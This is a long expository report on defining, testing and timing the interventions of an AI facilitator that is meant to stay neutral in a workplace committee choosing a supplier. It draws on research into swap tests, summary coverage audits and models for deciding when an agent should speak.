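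A better rule is to report the number of supporters separately from the reasons. The agent writes that four members favour Arden and one favours Birch, then gives each distinct reason once, at similar length, however many people gave it. Suppose the four have posted twelve messages containing four distinct reasons, and Marek has posted three messages containing three. Dividing the space by supporters or by messages would give Arden 80% of it, while dividing it by reasons gives Arden about 57%. A member could gain space by splitting one reason into several, so the agent should merge reasons that the same objection would defeat, and members should be able to object if it merges them badly. If nobody favours Calder, the agent should report that too, along with any reasons members have given for choosing Calder.

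#### A false claim that helps one side

Marek's slip about Arden's price helps the supplier he prefers. The agent can't check everything, so somebody chooses what it checks, and that choice determines who gets corrected. For example, an agent that checks prices but not defect rates will correct Marek more often than Ines. This is a better reason to object to the correction than its effect on votes.

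The mediators' standards call for honesty among participants and informed choices. They let mediators provide information they are qualified to give, but don't require them to correct every mistake. An agent would have trouble meeting those standards if it stayed silent while five people voted on a price it had good reason to think was wrong.

The company can keep the rule and still address the complaint about selection. Before the discussion starts, it publishes a list of the figures the agent will check, such as annual price, delivery time and defect rate, and the smallest difference the agent will point out, say 2%. The agent applies the list to every supplier and every speaker, whether an error helps or hurts the supplier. When it points out a difference, it names the document and asks for anything newer: "Arden's written quote gives 46,000 euros a year. Is there a more recent price?"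 It doesn't add that the group should reconsider Arden.

Some suppliers may still document more than others. If only Arden has put its defect rate in writing, the agent can catch false claims about Arden's defect rate but not about Birch's. The published list should show such gaps, so that members don't assume a claim about Birch is true just because the agent didn't correct it.

#### A member who says nothing

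Joy has not posted anything about the suppliers. Inviting her to speak is only a process intervention, but it will probably help Arden, because the one thing she knows that the others don't is that Arden handled a recall well. A supporter of Birch could fairly object if Joy had told the agent about the recall in private and the agent then invited her because of it. The agent would be using a question about participation to bring in evidence for one side.

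Leaving Joy alone also favours the committee members who already talk a lot. They are in the position of the older child in an example Iwasa repeats from Alan Montefiore. Two children ask their father to settle a dispute, and the older, stronger child wins whether he stays out of it or helps both equally. Under the mediators' standards, when someone has difficulty taking part, the mediator should explore changes that would make it possible. But Joy may have no difficulty. She may have read everything and agree with it.

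So the agent should decide whom to invite based only on how much each member has said about the choice, not on what it knows or guesses about their views. It should treat everyone who falls below the threshold the same way, ask about all three suppliers, and accept "nothing to add" as an answer. It could also ask each of the five members to post one fact the others may not know, which would avoid singling out Joy. The answers may still help one supplier more than the others, but the agent will not have chosen which one.

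### Whether neutrality is possible at all

Fisher and colleagues argue that no AI system can be completely neutral in politics, and most of their reasons also apply to a committee. The middle position is still a position, and staying out favours the stronger side. Neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone shares. Nobody could confirm that a system was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and a decision-maker's real intentions are hard to know. The technical obstacles are that training data and human ratings carry people's biases, and that a model's outputs vary at random, so it can be neutral on average and still favour one side in a particular answer.

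Iwasa uses arithmetic to show why a midpoint doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Marek wants a one-year contract and Ines wants five years. A three-year contract is equally far from both. But if Tom wants three years, he gets everything he asked for, and no number is equally far from what all three want. Iwasa points out that a state could come closer to neutrality by choosing a number absurdly far from what anyone wants. A thousand-year contract would disappoint Marek, Ines and Tom almost equally. An agent that refuses every question about the suppliers is neutral in much the same way, because it helps none of them.

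Fisher and colleagues conclude that developers should approximate neutrality, and they describe eight ways to do so, each with drawbacks. Some make sense only with a single user. For example, a system that mirrors its user's bias can't mirror five people with different views in one channel. Uniform neutrality, their term for giving consistent responses whoever is asking, suits the committee much better and is a form of equal treatment.

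One reading of Raz is that neutrality can be a matter of degree, but Iwasa reads him as arguing that a state can't even approximate it. This disagreement matters less if the deployer asks only for equal treatment, which can be tested without knowing how the vote would have gone otherwise. A tester can swap two names in a transcript, run the agent many times and count how often its behaviour changes.

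The point about values is also a weaker objection than it seems. Patten treats neutrality as following from other values, which don't need to be neutral themselves. A country might stay neutral in a quarrel between two others to preserve its friendship with a third. The company wants a neutral agent because it wants these five people to choose the supplier. That isn't a neutral view about who should decide, since head office might have preferred to choose, but it still gives the agent a reason not to favour a supplier.

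Random variation is a more serious problem for a committee, because it votes only once. If half of an agent's possible summaries lean towards Arden and half towards Birch, the agent is neutral on average, but the committee members who read one summary still get a biased one. In Stray and colleagues' study, the standard answers from xAI's Grok leaned towards conservatives on some issues and liberals on others. Grok's average gap was about the same as the balanced answer's, but it reached the Pareto frontier on only 5% of issues. A deployer can limit this variation by using fixed formats for summaries and corrections, and by checking how far individual messages lean as well as the average.

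### When neutrality protects a wrong

A neutral agent can also give an error or an injustice more respect than it deserves. Fisher and colleagues tested several models from around 2024 on questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, where they thought a direct answer was appropriate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered several viewpoints in 68.8% of cases and avoided the question in another 16.7%. Another model labelled these answers, and newer models may behave differently. An agent summarizing a committee's discussion could make the same mistake by writing "some members feel that Arden costs 64,000 euros". When there is a document to check, separating facts from values prevents this. When the evidence is incomplete, the agent should report how strong it is rather than present every claim as equally likely.

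Injustice is harder to deal with. Suppose an inspector finds that Calder locks the fire exits during night shifts. If the agent lists this under disadvantages, next to a slightly longer delivery time, it treats the workers' safety as a matter of taste. Patten replies that neutrality does not cover ideas of the good life that deny others a fair chance to pursue their own, and that even where it applies, stronger reasons can outweigh it. Similarly, if someone uses a mediation to further a crime, the mediator should take appropriate steps, which can include ending the mediation.

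The company can set similar limits by listing conditions that every supplier must meet, such as food-safety certification and compliance with labour law. The agent then points out apparent breaches by any supplier and leaves people to investigate. The list expresses the company's values, and it can hide a preference. If the company demands a defect rate that only Arden can meet, it has chosen Arden before the committee begins. The company should therefore publish the list before it sees the quotes. The list can't cover every possible wrong. If a member raises one that is missing, the agent can only report it as a reason and ask the committee whether that wrong should rule a supplier out.

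### A definition for the committee's agent

The core of the definition can be written as a formula. Let T be everything the agent can see, including the suppliers' documents, and let A(T) be what it does next, including staying silent. Let σ exchange two members or two suppliers everywhere in T. The agent treats them equally if

A(σ(T)) = σ(A(T)).

If Arden and Birch swapped names throughout the channel and the documents, the agent should act at the same point and post the same message with the names swapped. Because its outputs vary, testers have to run both versions many times and compare how often the agent takes each action. Ruth's power to set the agenda and the deadline is the one exception.

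An agent that always recommends the cheapest supplier would pass this test, since the cheapest supplier keeps its price when its name changes. The definition therefore needs further conditions:

- *Values*: the agent doesn't rank the suppliers or suggest how much any criterion should count. It may describe a trade-off in figures.
- *Facts*: it checks only the figures on the published list, uses the same margin for every supplier and speaker, and names the document it relies on. It reports disputed facts as disputed.
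- *Summaries*: it reports how many members favour each supplier, then gives each distinct reason once in no more than 25 words.
- *Invitations*: it decides whom to invite only from how much members have said, and asks about all three suppliers.
- *Interests*: nobody rewards or tunes the agent according to which supplier wins, and the company discloses any ties that it or the agent's maker has to a supplier.
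- *Limits*: it points out apparent breaches of the company's published conditions, whichever supplier they concern.

None of these conditions requires the agent to affect all sides equally. If nine out of ten corrections help Arden, the company should check whether the list of figures is lopsided, but members may have made more mistakes about Arden.

Suppose the agent's summary on Thursday begins, "Arden is the clear favourite, although Marek has some concerns about cost." This fails the condition on summaries because it describes Arden's support with a flattering phrase instead of a number and reduces Marek's three reasons to one. It would pass if it began, "Four members favour Arden and one favours Birch," and then gave all seven reasons, one line each.

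## Testing whether the agent is neutral

A swap test checks for equal treatment by swapping two members or two suppliers in a transcript and comparing what the agent does. An agent that always left out the minority's reasons would still pass, as long as it did so whoever was in the minority. So the tester also needs a coverage audit, which compares the agent's summaries with what members wrote. Both methods test what the agent says, but not how it affects the committee's choice. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) warns that a facilitator presented as neutral can still redirect a group's money.

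### Running a swap test

The tester starts with transcripts of discussions in which members disagree, including some where a senior member takes a side. In one experiment in *Belief in Authority* (2026), GPT-4o was biased towards authority only when the authority took a clear position. Testing only with transcripts in which Ruth chairs without taking a side could therefore miss a bias in her favour.

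The tester then makes a second version of each transcript by exchanging one thing and leaving the rest alone.

| What the tester exchanges | What stays the same | Bias this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Two members' names | Messages, ranks and order | Favouring a gender or background that a name suggests |
| Two members' ranks | Names, messages and order | Deferring to seniority |
| Two members' places in the discussion | Names, ranks and wording | Favouring whoever spoke first or last |
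| Two suppliers' names | Prices, defect rates and all other facts | Favouring a familiar company |

This takes more care than a search-and-replace. If Ruth and Joy trade ranks, a junior buyer announces the deadline, and the agent may react to that oddity rather than to the rank. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, dealt with this problem when swapping the gender in care records from a London local authority. Rickman first removed records that would make no sense after the swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, then used the language model Llama 3 to clean up each remaining record and write a version with the other gender. Rickman kept only the 617 pairs in which both versions had the same number of sentences and the same number of words in each sentence, not counting words like "man" and "woman".

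Next, the tester runs both versions with the agent's real instructions and documents. For each summary, they note whose argument comes first and how many words it gets. They also record whom the agent invites to speak, which errors it corrects and whether it recommends a supplier. The scorer should not know which version they are reading.

A neutrality test also has to count the times the agent stays silent or doesn't pick a side. Lee (2026), in *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict*, asked six models to settle disputes, running each version 200 times. In a quarrel between a dog owner and a cat owner, GPT-5.6 blamed the dog owner 177 times. When Lee made the dog owner a prosecutor and the cat owner a police officer, that fell to 146, because the model more often held the two equally responsible. Almost all the answers that blamed one side still blamed the dog owner, so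 a tester who counted only those would have seen no change. In the committee, an agent might correct every error that hurts Ruth's case and stay silent about some that hurt Joy's. A tester who looks only at the corrections it posts would miss this.

Swap tests find differences, but these vary a lot between models. In Rickman's study, Llama 3's summaries showed no significant differences by gender, while those by Google's Gemma described men's health problems more directly and played down women's needs more often. In Lee's study, two people in a scenario had the same eye injury and each blamed the other. All six models treated them equally in every run until Lee called one a surgeon and the other a painter. Grok then blamed the painter in 193 of 200 runs, Qwen in 171 and Gemini in 146, while GPT and Llama still treated both equally every time and Claude nearly always did. Lee's study is a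 preprint by one researcher, who wrote the scenarios and coded the answers, so the exact counts matter less than the differences between models.

Model size may explain some of the variation. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) had AI agents of different status try to persuade each other. High-status agents had a larger advantage with small models such as Llama 3.1 8B than with GPT-5, but no model was entirely free of this effect. A company that moves its agent to a smaller, cheaper model should repeat the test.

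An agent sometimes has a good reason to answer differently when two people's roles are swapped. There is a weak reason to blame the painter, as some models did, since a swinging brush can hit someone in the eye and surgeons have steady hands. Job titles can also provide better reasons. Ines works in quality control, so the agent may reasonably treat her as better informed about defect rates than Tom. Swapping seniority gives a clearer test than swapping expertise, so the tester should swap ranks, and only in discussions where rank has no bearing on who is right.

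### A worked example with 200 pairs

Suppose the company has 200 transcripts, each with a disagreement between two people. For each transcript, the tester picks one of the two people at random, say Sam, and makes two versions. Sam is a manager and the other person is a buyer in the first version, and they swap titles in the second. The tester then checks whether the agent's summary of each version puts Sam's argument first.

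| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Sam comes first only as manager | 31 |
| Sam comes first only as buyer | 10 |
| The order is the same both times | 159 |

An agent with no bias would also change the order in some pairs, because its outputs vary at random, but it would do so about equally often in each direction. McNemar's test therefore ignores the 159 unchanged pairs and asks whether 31 against 10 is too lopsided to be chance:

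(31 − 10)² / (31 + 10) = 21² / 41 ≈ 10.8

An unbiased agent would produce a value this high only about once in a thousand tests (p ≈ 0.001), so the title almost certainly affected the order. The effect is moderate, since being a manager moved Sam to the front in a net 21 of 200 pairs, or about 10%. The other changes may be random, which the tester can check by running identical transcripts twice and counting how often the order changes.

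The result doesn't show whether going first helps anyone win a vote, or whether the agent favours a supplier. It also depends on having 200 separate transcripts. Running 20 transcripts ten times each would give much weaker evidence, because one odd transcript could supply ten of the changes. A tester who checks twenty independent features of an unbiased agent has a 64% chance of finding at least one with p below 0.05, so the company should choose its main measure in advance.

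Small tests often miss bias. With 20 pairs, the same bias would move about three pairs towards the manager and one away. The statistic would be 1 and p about 0.32, so a company that reads a few pairs by eye will probably conclude that the agent is neutral.

An even split wouldn't prove neutrality either. If 20 pairs moved each way, the statistic would be zero, but the agent might still favour managers when the group discusses price and juniors when it discusses quality. Lee found that job titles had opposite effects on two models. In the test scenario, two people in a disaster needed the last sleeping bag, one with a stiff hand and the other with a ringing ear. Without job titles, Claude gave it to the person with the stiff hand in 161 of 200 runs and Llama did so in 198. When that person was a surgeon and the other a nurse, Claude's count rose to 197 and Llama's fell to 33. Averaging the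 two models would hide much of this difference, and averaging over topics can hide similar differences within a single agent, so the tester should also report results by topic.

### Auditing what the summaries leave out

In a coverage audit, two people separately read a transcript and list every distinct point each member made. They do this before seeing the agent's summary, and then settle their differences. They mark which points support the majority's choice and which support another option. Finally, they check which points a reader could learn from the summary alone.

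A summary can also include a point but distort it. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) sorts errors in conversation summaries into types, including missing a turn, crediting a turn to the wrong speaker and presenting a speaker's claim as fact. "Arden costs 64,000 euros" would be an error of the last type, because it is only Marek's claim.

One summary contains too few points to judge, so the company should combine many. Suppose that across 40 discussions, the summaries keep 144 of the majority's 160 points (90%) and 84 of the minority's 120 (70%). The cause might be repetition, because four people repeat their points more than one person does. To check, the auditors can look at majority points that were made only once. If about 70% of those survive too, the agent is more likely to drop points it reads only once, whichever side made them. This still hurts the minority, and it could also remove Joy's fact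 about the recall, even if she is on the winning side.

In one version of this problem, which researchers call "opinion smoothing", a summary merges varied opinions into a single overall sentiment and hides strong minority views (*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, 2026).

The largest test of this is *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), which compared how 18 models summarize people's opinions. For two of its questions, 1,000 people in the United States each gave an opinion and said whether they thought it differed from most people's. A scoring model trained on human ratings then estimated, from 0 to 1, how well each summary represented each opinion. Every model represented the self-described minority less well. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on how AI changes people's lives. Both gaps are small, but randomly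 chosen groups of opinions differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The researchers also used software to find opinions that were unusual in content. Summaries represented these less well too, by 0.03 to 0.04 on average, but they overlapped by less than 10% with the opinions of people who felt outnumbered. An audit of the committee should likewise track both Marek, who is outvoted, and Joy, whose reason is unusual.

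In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise 50 debates from the European Parliament. Most models represented speakers from the middle of a debate worst, and the two smallest left many of them out entirely. The debates averaged about 25 speeches, so this may be less of a problem in a short channel discussion, but a week of messages from five people can easily be longer than these debates. The Claude models also included more of what left-of-centre parties said.

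Cunningham and colleagues automated their audit by having a separate model reconstruct what each speaker had said from the summary alone. Software then compared the reconstructions with the original speech. They needed a new method because common scores for summaries handle omissions badly. In a toy debate between three people, a summary that ignored one speaker scored 0.69 on a standard measure of word overlap, while a fair paraphrase scored 0.07. Three people checked a sample of the reconstructions and judged 96% of them accurate.

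Not every study finds that models do worse than people. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) had AI agents play the lawmakers of six Swiss parties and deliberate on 12 national votes. The resulting statements covered more of each party's range of opinion than the party's own press release did. But those opinions came from the simulated lawmakers, and a party usually writes a press release to look united. For the committee, it would be fairer to compare the agent's summary with one written by Ruth.

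Asking a model to be fair may not be enough. Cunningham and colleagues told their models to give all speakers equal attention, but this made no significant difference to the bias against the middle. Summarising each speech separately and then combining the results by theme reduced it. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) had more success with prompts that present opinions by how common they are, especially with larger models. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they measured different kinds of unfairness. For the committee, it seems safer to have the agent list each member's reasons before it writes the summary.

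The auditors can also test whether a summary is good enough to decide from. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026), a model writes notes on a discussion for someone who must decide later and can't see the transcript. A model then chooses an option using only the notes. A company could run a similar test with a hidden-profile task, where the best option is known. If people choose correctly from the full transcript but wrongly from the summary, the summary has probably lost important information.

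### The Habermas Machine

The best-known attempt to have AI write fairly for a divided group is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described in *Science* in 2024. Each member of a group writes an opinion, and a language model drafts several possible group statements. A second model predicts how much each member would endorse each draft (*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, 2026). These predictions rank the drafts for each member, and a voting rule combines the rankings to pick a statement (*Democratic AI is Possible*, 2024). Members then criticise the chosen statement, and the system revises it.

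*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that the study involved 5,734 UK residents in 2023 and that the system used Chinchilla, a model that is now very old. More than 56% of participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators. People approved of the revised statements more than the first ones, and groups ended up less divided.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the first statements weighted majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, while the revised statements gave the minority more than its share. Yet *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* reports that support tended to rise more for majority positions than for minority ones. These findings are compatible because the first is about the text and the second is about what people thought afterwards. A generous summary of Marek's reasons may still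 leave him more isolated than before.

Critics have mostly objected to the aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises several of them. Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas himself didn't think discussion should be steered towards agreement. Palomo Hernández points out that choosing what to optimise, which data to train on and how to combine opinions already builds in a view of what deliberation is for. Oleart and Palomo Hernández argue that such tools take the politics out of political questions. These objections matter less for a committee with a deadline to choose a supplier, but a statement that everyone can endorse could still leave out a reason that should have changed their minds.

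In later work described in *Habermolt* (2026), Fish and colleagues studied how to choose a set of statements that together represent opinions in proportion, which avoids forcing everyone into one text. *Habermolt* itself proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, to reduce the effort of reading, writing and coming back. These representatives are close to the delegate role and have the same problem with consent.

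The committee could borrow the round of criticism. The agent would post a draft summary on Thursday morning, and any member could point out a missing reason before the final version. Persistent critics might gain space in the summary, but the 25-word limit on each reason restricts how much.

### The AI companies' own tests

The companies that make the models also test them for bias, mainly on politics. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, which cover 100 topics in five versions each, ranging from an angry liberal version to an angry conservative one. GPT-5 then grades the answers from 0 (unbiased) to 1, checking whether they dismiss the user's view, amplify it, state political opinions as the model's own, cover only one side or refuse without good reason.

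Among OpenAI's older models, the worst-case scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. OpenAI says the GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. The models showed little bias on neutral questions, more on charged ones, and the most on charged liberal ones. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers show political bias, but most conversations aren't about politics, so this figure gives little information about how the model handles political ones.

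Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses a kind of swap test, with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. One request in a pair might ask for a case for the Democrats' healthcare policy, and the other for a case for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether each pair of answers was equally helpful, and the share that passed was as follows.

| Model | Even-handed pairs |
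|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

The comparison is rough because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their standing instructions while GPT-5 and Gemini had none, and Anthropic says that such instructions can noticeably change the result. All these models also now have successors. People may see a slant that a grading model does not detect. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, reports on a study in which both Republicans and Democrats thought that popular models leaned left.

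Even a perfect score on these tests would not show how an agent behaves in a group, because each request comes from one person and the two sides are never in the same conversation. An agent that gives Marek an excellent case for Birch and Ines an equally good one for Arden would do well on Anthropic's test, but it would break the committee's rules twice. In the channel, Marek and Ines read the same message, so its order, length and omissions can favour one of them. The agent also makes choices that don't come up with a single user, such as whom to invite and whose mistake to correct.

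Anthropic's test also grades only one answer to one short prompt. A bias like Lisa's, towards whoever dominates the discussion, needs a longer conversation to develop. A tester can look for it by running the swap test at several points in a long transcript and checking whether the gap grows.

### How these tests mislead

Reading hundreds of summaries by hand is slow, so testers often have a model score them, but that model may be biased. Rickman considered three tools that measure how positive a text is, and first tried them on the original pairs of care records, which differed only in gender. One tool gave the two versions significantly different scores, so Rickman dropped it. Otherwise its bias would have looked like bias in the summaries. The company can check its scoring model the same way, by giving it one summary twice with only the names swapped.

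A judge can also be consistent without being right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of Anthropic's pairs, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar test, but two models may make the same mistakes. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, no general-purpose model's ratings correlated above 0.4 with people's. The judge trained for the task reached about 0.48, which is still low. People should therefore score at least a sample by hand.

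A judge can also mistake stock phrases for neutrality. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, as grader, sometimes passed answers that merely said the issue was complex and that people had different perspectives. If the committee's agent wrote "all three suppliers have their strengths" every time, it would pass any swap test, because its answer would be the same whoever the manager was. It would score very badly in a coverage audit, so it makes sense to run both.

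Finally, the test transcripts may not resemble the real group, particularly if AI agents write them because real discussions are scarce and often confidential. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) used agents to replay 100 human discussions of a logic puzzle, with one agent starting from each person's initial answer. About a fifth of the people never posted, compared with only 0.2% of the agents. In the 45 groups where every person had posted, 51% of the human groups ended in full agreement. The agents replaying those groups did so 85% of the time, or 96% when the model reasoned before answering.

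Simulated groups may therefore lack the quiet members and stubborn minorities that the tests are meant to protect. Shao used one main model and one puzzle with a correct answer, so the gap may differ for a choice between suppliers. Still, the company would do better to use real discussions, with the members' permission, or to ask employees to act out last year's choice of supplier. The transcripts should also list the members who said nothing, because otherwise the company can't test whom the agent invites to speak.

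## Deciding when the agent should speak

An agent that passes every neutrality test can still annoy people by speaking at the wrong time. The committee's role statement lets the agent point out Marek's wrong price, but it doesn't settle whether the agent should do so immediately, three messages later or never. The agent makes a false intervention when it speaks and participants would have preferred silence at that moment, and a missed intervention when it stays silent and they would have wanted it to speak. Making an agent quieter usually reduces false interventions but increases missed ones, so the deployer has to decide how bad each is.

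### The basic rule

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz worked out how to make this trade-off for a single user. His program, LookOut, read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Horvitz assigned a value to each of the four combinations of whether the program acts and whether the user wants help. The program should act when acting has the higher expected value.

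The same reasoning works for a group. Let p be the probability that the group would want a certain message at this moment. Let B be the benefit of sending it if they want it, and C the cost of sending it if they don't, both compared with silence. Speaking is then worth

pB − (1 − p)C

more than silence, so the agent should speak only if

p > C / (B + C).

Suppose correcting a price is worth 10 units to the committee and an unwanted message does 1 unit of harm to each reader. In a group of 5, C is 5 and the threshold is 5/15, or 1/3. In a group of 20, C is 20 and the threshold is 20/30, or 2/3. If a correction has an even chance of being welcome, the agent should therefore post it in the committee's channel of 5 but not in a channel of 20.

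This assumes that B stays the same as the group grows, which is reasonable when the group makes one decision together. If every reader gained separately from the message, B would grow as fast as C and the threshold wouldn't move. If only Joy needs to know what a payment term means, B is small while C grows with every reader, so the agent should answer her privately.

Only the ratio of B to C matters, so the deployer doesn't need to assign an absolute value to anyone's attention. It can ask the members how many unwanted messages they would tolerate for each useful one. If they say two, B is twice C and the threshold is 1/3.

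Estimating p is harder. A language model can state a probability, but members may not welcome seven out of ten messages that it rates at 70%. The deployer can check this by asking members to rate past messages and comparing their ratings with the model's estimates. Some systems instead have a model score a message's helpfulness from 0 to 100, with a threshold of 70, but a fixed threshold doesn't adjust for the size of the group.

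Horvitz also allowed a third option, in which LookOut asked whether the user wanted help when it was only fairly confident, and withdrew if the user was too busy to reply. In a group, the agent can raise a virtual hand or post a one-line notice. Suppose that glancing at a notice has a value of −0.2 for each committee member, or −1 in total, and that members open it only if they want the message. The notice is worth 10p − 1, while speaking is worth 15p − 5. Silence is then best when p is below 0.1, the notice between 0.1 and 0.8, and speaking above 0.8.

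The notice is the best option over such a wide range because it causes little disruption, but this is only true if people feel free to ignore it. In the video-call study with the agent Lisa, pairs usually let it speak when it raised its hand, out of curiosity or politeness.

### The value of waiting

The rule so far compares speaking now with never speaking, but the agent can usually speak later. Horvitz recommended weighing the benefits and drawbacks of delaying an action until it would distract people less.

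When Marek posts the wrong price, Ines is halfway through typing her message about Arden's defect rate. Suppose that p is 0.6 now and would be 0.9 once she has posted, and that there is a 70% chance of such an opening before the vote. If no opening comes, the agent stays silent and adds nothing. The two choices are worth:

- *Speaking now*: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4
- *Waiting*: 0.7 × (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5) = 0.7 × 8.5 = 5.95

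The agent should wait, even though 0.6 is well above the threshold of 1/3. It should speak now if the chance of a better opening falls below 4/8.5, or about 47%. If Ruth writes that she is about to call the vote, the agent should correct the price immediately, even if someone is typing.

Delay can also make the correction less useful, because more replies will have relied on the wrong figure. If the delay reduces the value of the later message by d, waiting is better only while 0.7 × (8.5 − d) is more than 4, so d must be below about 2.8. The agent should repeat this comparison after each new message. Asking a model whether to speak now is a poor substitute, because models tend to speak too early.

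### Mechanisms in use

Few systems for groups calculate these values. Most use a simpler mechanism that gets at some of the same considerations.

| Mechanism | When the agent speaks | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply when mentioned | Somebody addresses it | Makes no unprompted interventions | Misses errors that nobody has noticed |
| Fixed schedule | After a set time or number of messages | Members know when to expect it | Ignores the state of the discussion |
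| Trained classifier | A model trained on labelled conversations predicts that it should | Is fast and easy to test | Copies the labellers' taste |
| Scored private thoughts | A thought it has drafted scores highly enough | Judges a specific message | May score the wrong thing |
| Small model gating a large one | The small model calls the large one | Costs less to run | The large model can't catch what the small one misses |
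| Learned policy | Rules learned from past discussions call for it | Fits the rules to the situation | Depends on who or what judged the rules |

Replying only when mentioned amounts to setting p to zero until somebody asks. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts*, object that repeatedly prompting an agent is cumbersome and can disrupt a group's conversation. An agent following this rule also leaves Marek's price uncorrected. Still, the rule suits channels where an unasked message would rarely be useful, and a deployer can easily check that the agent follows it.

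A fixed schedule does not depend on p. This works for messages that people expect, such as a draft summary every Thursday morning, but poorly for corrections. A schedule can also control when the agent checks the discussion instead of when it speaks. *GroupGPT* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system, MUCA, that calls a large model every three messages to decide whether to intervene. MUCA can stay silent after a check, but it may notice an error two messages late, and it runs the model many times without finding anything.

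#### Predicting the next speaker

A classifier can learn from past conversations who tends to speak next, and the agent can then take the turns the classifier assigns to it. Liu, Wu and colleagues tested this idea on chat logs in which 95% of the messages were open to anyone. They showed language models the last five messages and asked them to predict the next speaker. GPT-4o was right 70% of the time when the latest message was addressed to somebody, but only 12% of the time when it wasn't, which is about the same as guessing.

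The researchers then trained an older model, GPT-3.5, to answer "anyone" when a message addressed nobody in particular, and its accuracy rose to 81%. So a model could tell when anyone might speak next, but the text gave little sign of who would. Newer models may do better. But even perfect predictions wouldn't settle when an agent should speak, because what people usually do next is a weak guide to whether they need its help.

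#### Scoring private thoughts

Inner Thoughts, a framework by Liu, Wu and colleagues, has the agent think of things it might say before it decides whether to speak. The framework runs alongside the conversation in five stages. An event such as a new message triggers the process, and the agent then retrieves relevant memories, forms possible thoughts, scores its motivation to express each one, and decides whether to take part. To develop the scoring criteria, the researchers asked 24 people why they had spoken or held back in online group chats. The criteria include how relevant a thought is and whether it fills a gap in information.

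Participants preferred this agent more than 82% of the time to one that predicted the next speaker and then wrote a reply in a fixed persona. This was a weak baseline, because next-speaker prediction works badly when anyone can speak next.

The framework is also meant for social chat, where people often speak because they want to share something. In the paper's illustration, an AI tells friends that it taught a yoga class. In a committee, the value of a comment depends on how much the listeners would gain from it, and an agent with a strong "motivation" to mention something about Birch may have nothing the members need. A deployer could keep the five stages but score each draft on how much it would help the group and how much attention it would take.

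#### A small model in front of a large one

GroupGPT uses a small model to decide when to speak and a large one to write the message. The small model, which has 4 billion parameters, processes the last 20 messages and either stays silent or picks one of five kinds of intervention, such as correcting a fact or offering a suggestion. The large model, GPT-4o, writes a message only if the small one picks an intervention. Another small model first rewrites personal information so that GPT-4o doesn't receive it.

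Shen and colleagues estimate that a busy group with 1,500 messages a day would use about 2 billion input tokens a year if a large model handled everything, but 0.66 billion with their system. Tokens are the pieces of text that models process and companies charge for. Removing the small model lowered users' ratings of the agent's timing from 4.38 to 3.11 out of 5.

On the researchers' own test set, the small model chose correctly between speaking and staying silent 83% of the time, close to the human evaluators' 86%. Four large models with written instructions scored between 58% and 74%. These results may be weaker evidence for training a small model than they appear, because the people who labelled the test set deliberately favoured speaking too much over missing a chance to help. A large model could therefore lose points for silences that a real group would have welcomed.

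Random guessing scored 59%, slightly above GPT-4o. If the guesses were spread evenly over the six options, about 64% of the test cases called for the agent to speak. Few people would want an agent to speak at nearly two thirds of the points where it could. A deployer using a classifier like this one should retrain it on labels from its own members, because the labels determine how the agent balances speaking when it shouldn't against staying silent when it should speak.

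#### Rules learned from discussions

*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) describes GUIDE, a system in which a language model writes the facilitator's rules. The researchers first recorded 144 groups of three people, each doing three tasks: discussing a policy, negotiating over real money and choosing a charity. An AI facilitator took part, following instructions the researchers had written. A model then studied the transcripts and the participants' feedback and proposed rules. Another model judged these by comparing what a facilitator would do under the new rules with what it would do under the previous ones. After 30 rounds, GUIDE had 53 rules.

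Many of the most successful rules are about when the facilitator should stay quiet. For example, it should stay silent when messages arrive less than 20 seconds apart, and wait 60 to 90 seconds after somebody makes a controversial claim. If a participant posts before the facilitator sends a drafted message, the software discards the draft and reconsiders the conversation. The committee's agent should do the same, or it might correct the price just after Joy has done so.

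What the system learned depended heavily on the judge. An early version of the judge agreed poorly with people, and the rules the system learned from it included speaking at a fixed interval of turns, which no human annotator had endorsed.

With a better judge, GUIDE facilitated 462 conversations among new participants. It posted 4.0 messages per conversation, compared with 5.3 under the hand-written instructions, and reported friction fell from 1.60 to 1.42 on a five-point scale. But participants rated this facilitator less useful for productivity. The second set of participants began with lower expectations of AI facilitators, which explains only part of that gap. The researchers ran the two sets one after the other instead of assigning people at random, so other differences between the participants may also have affected the results.

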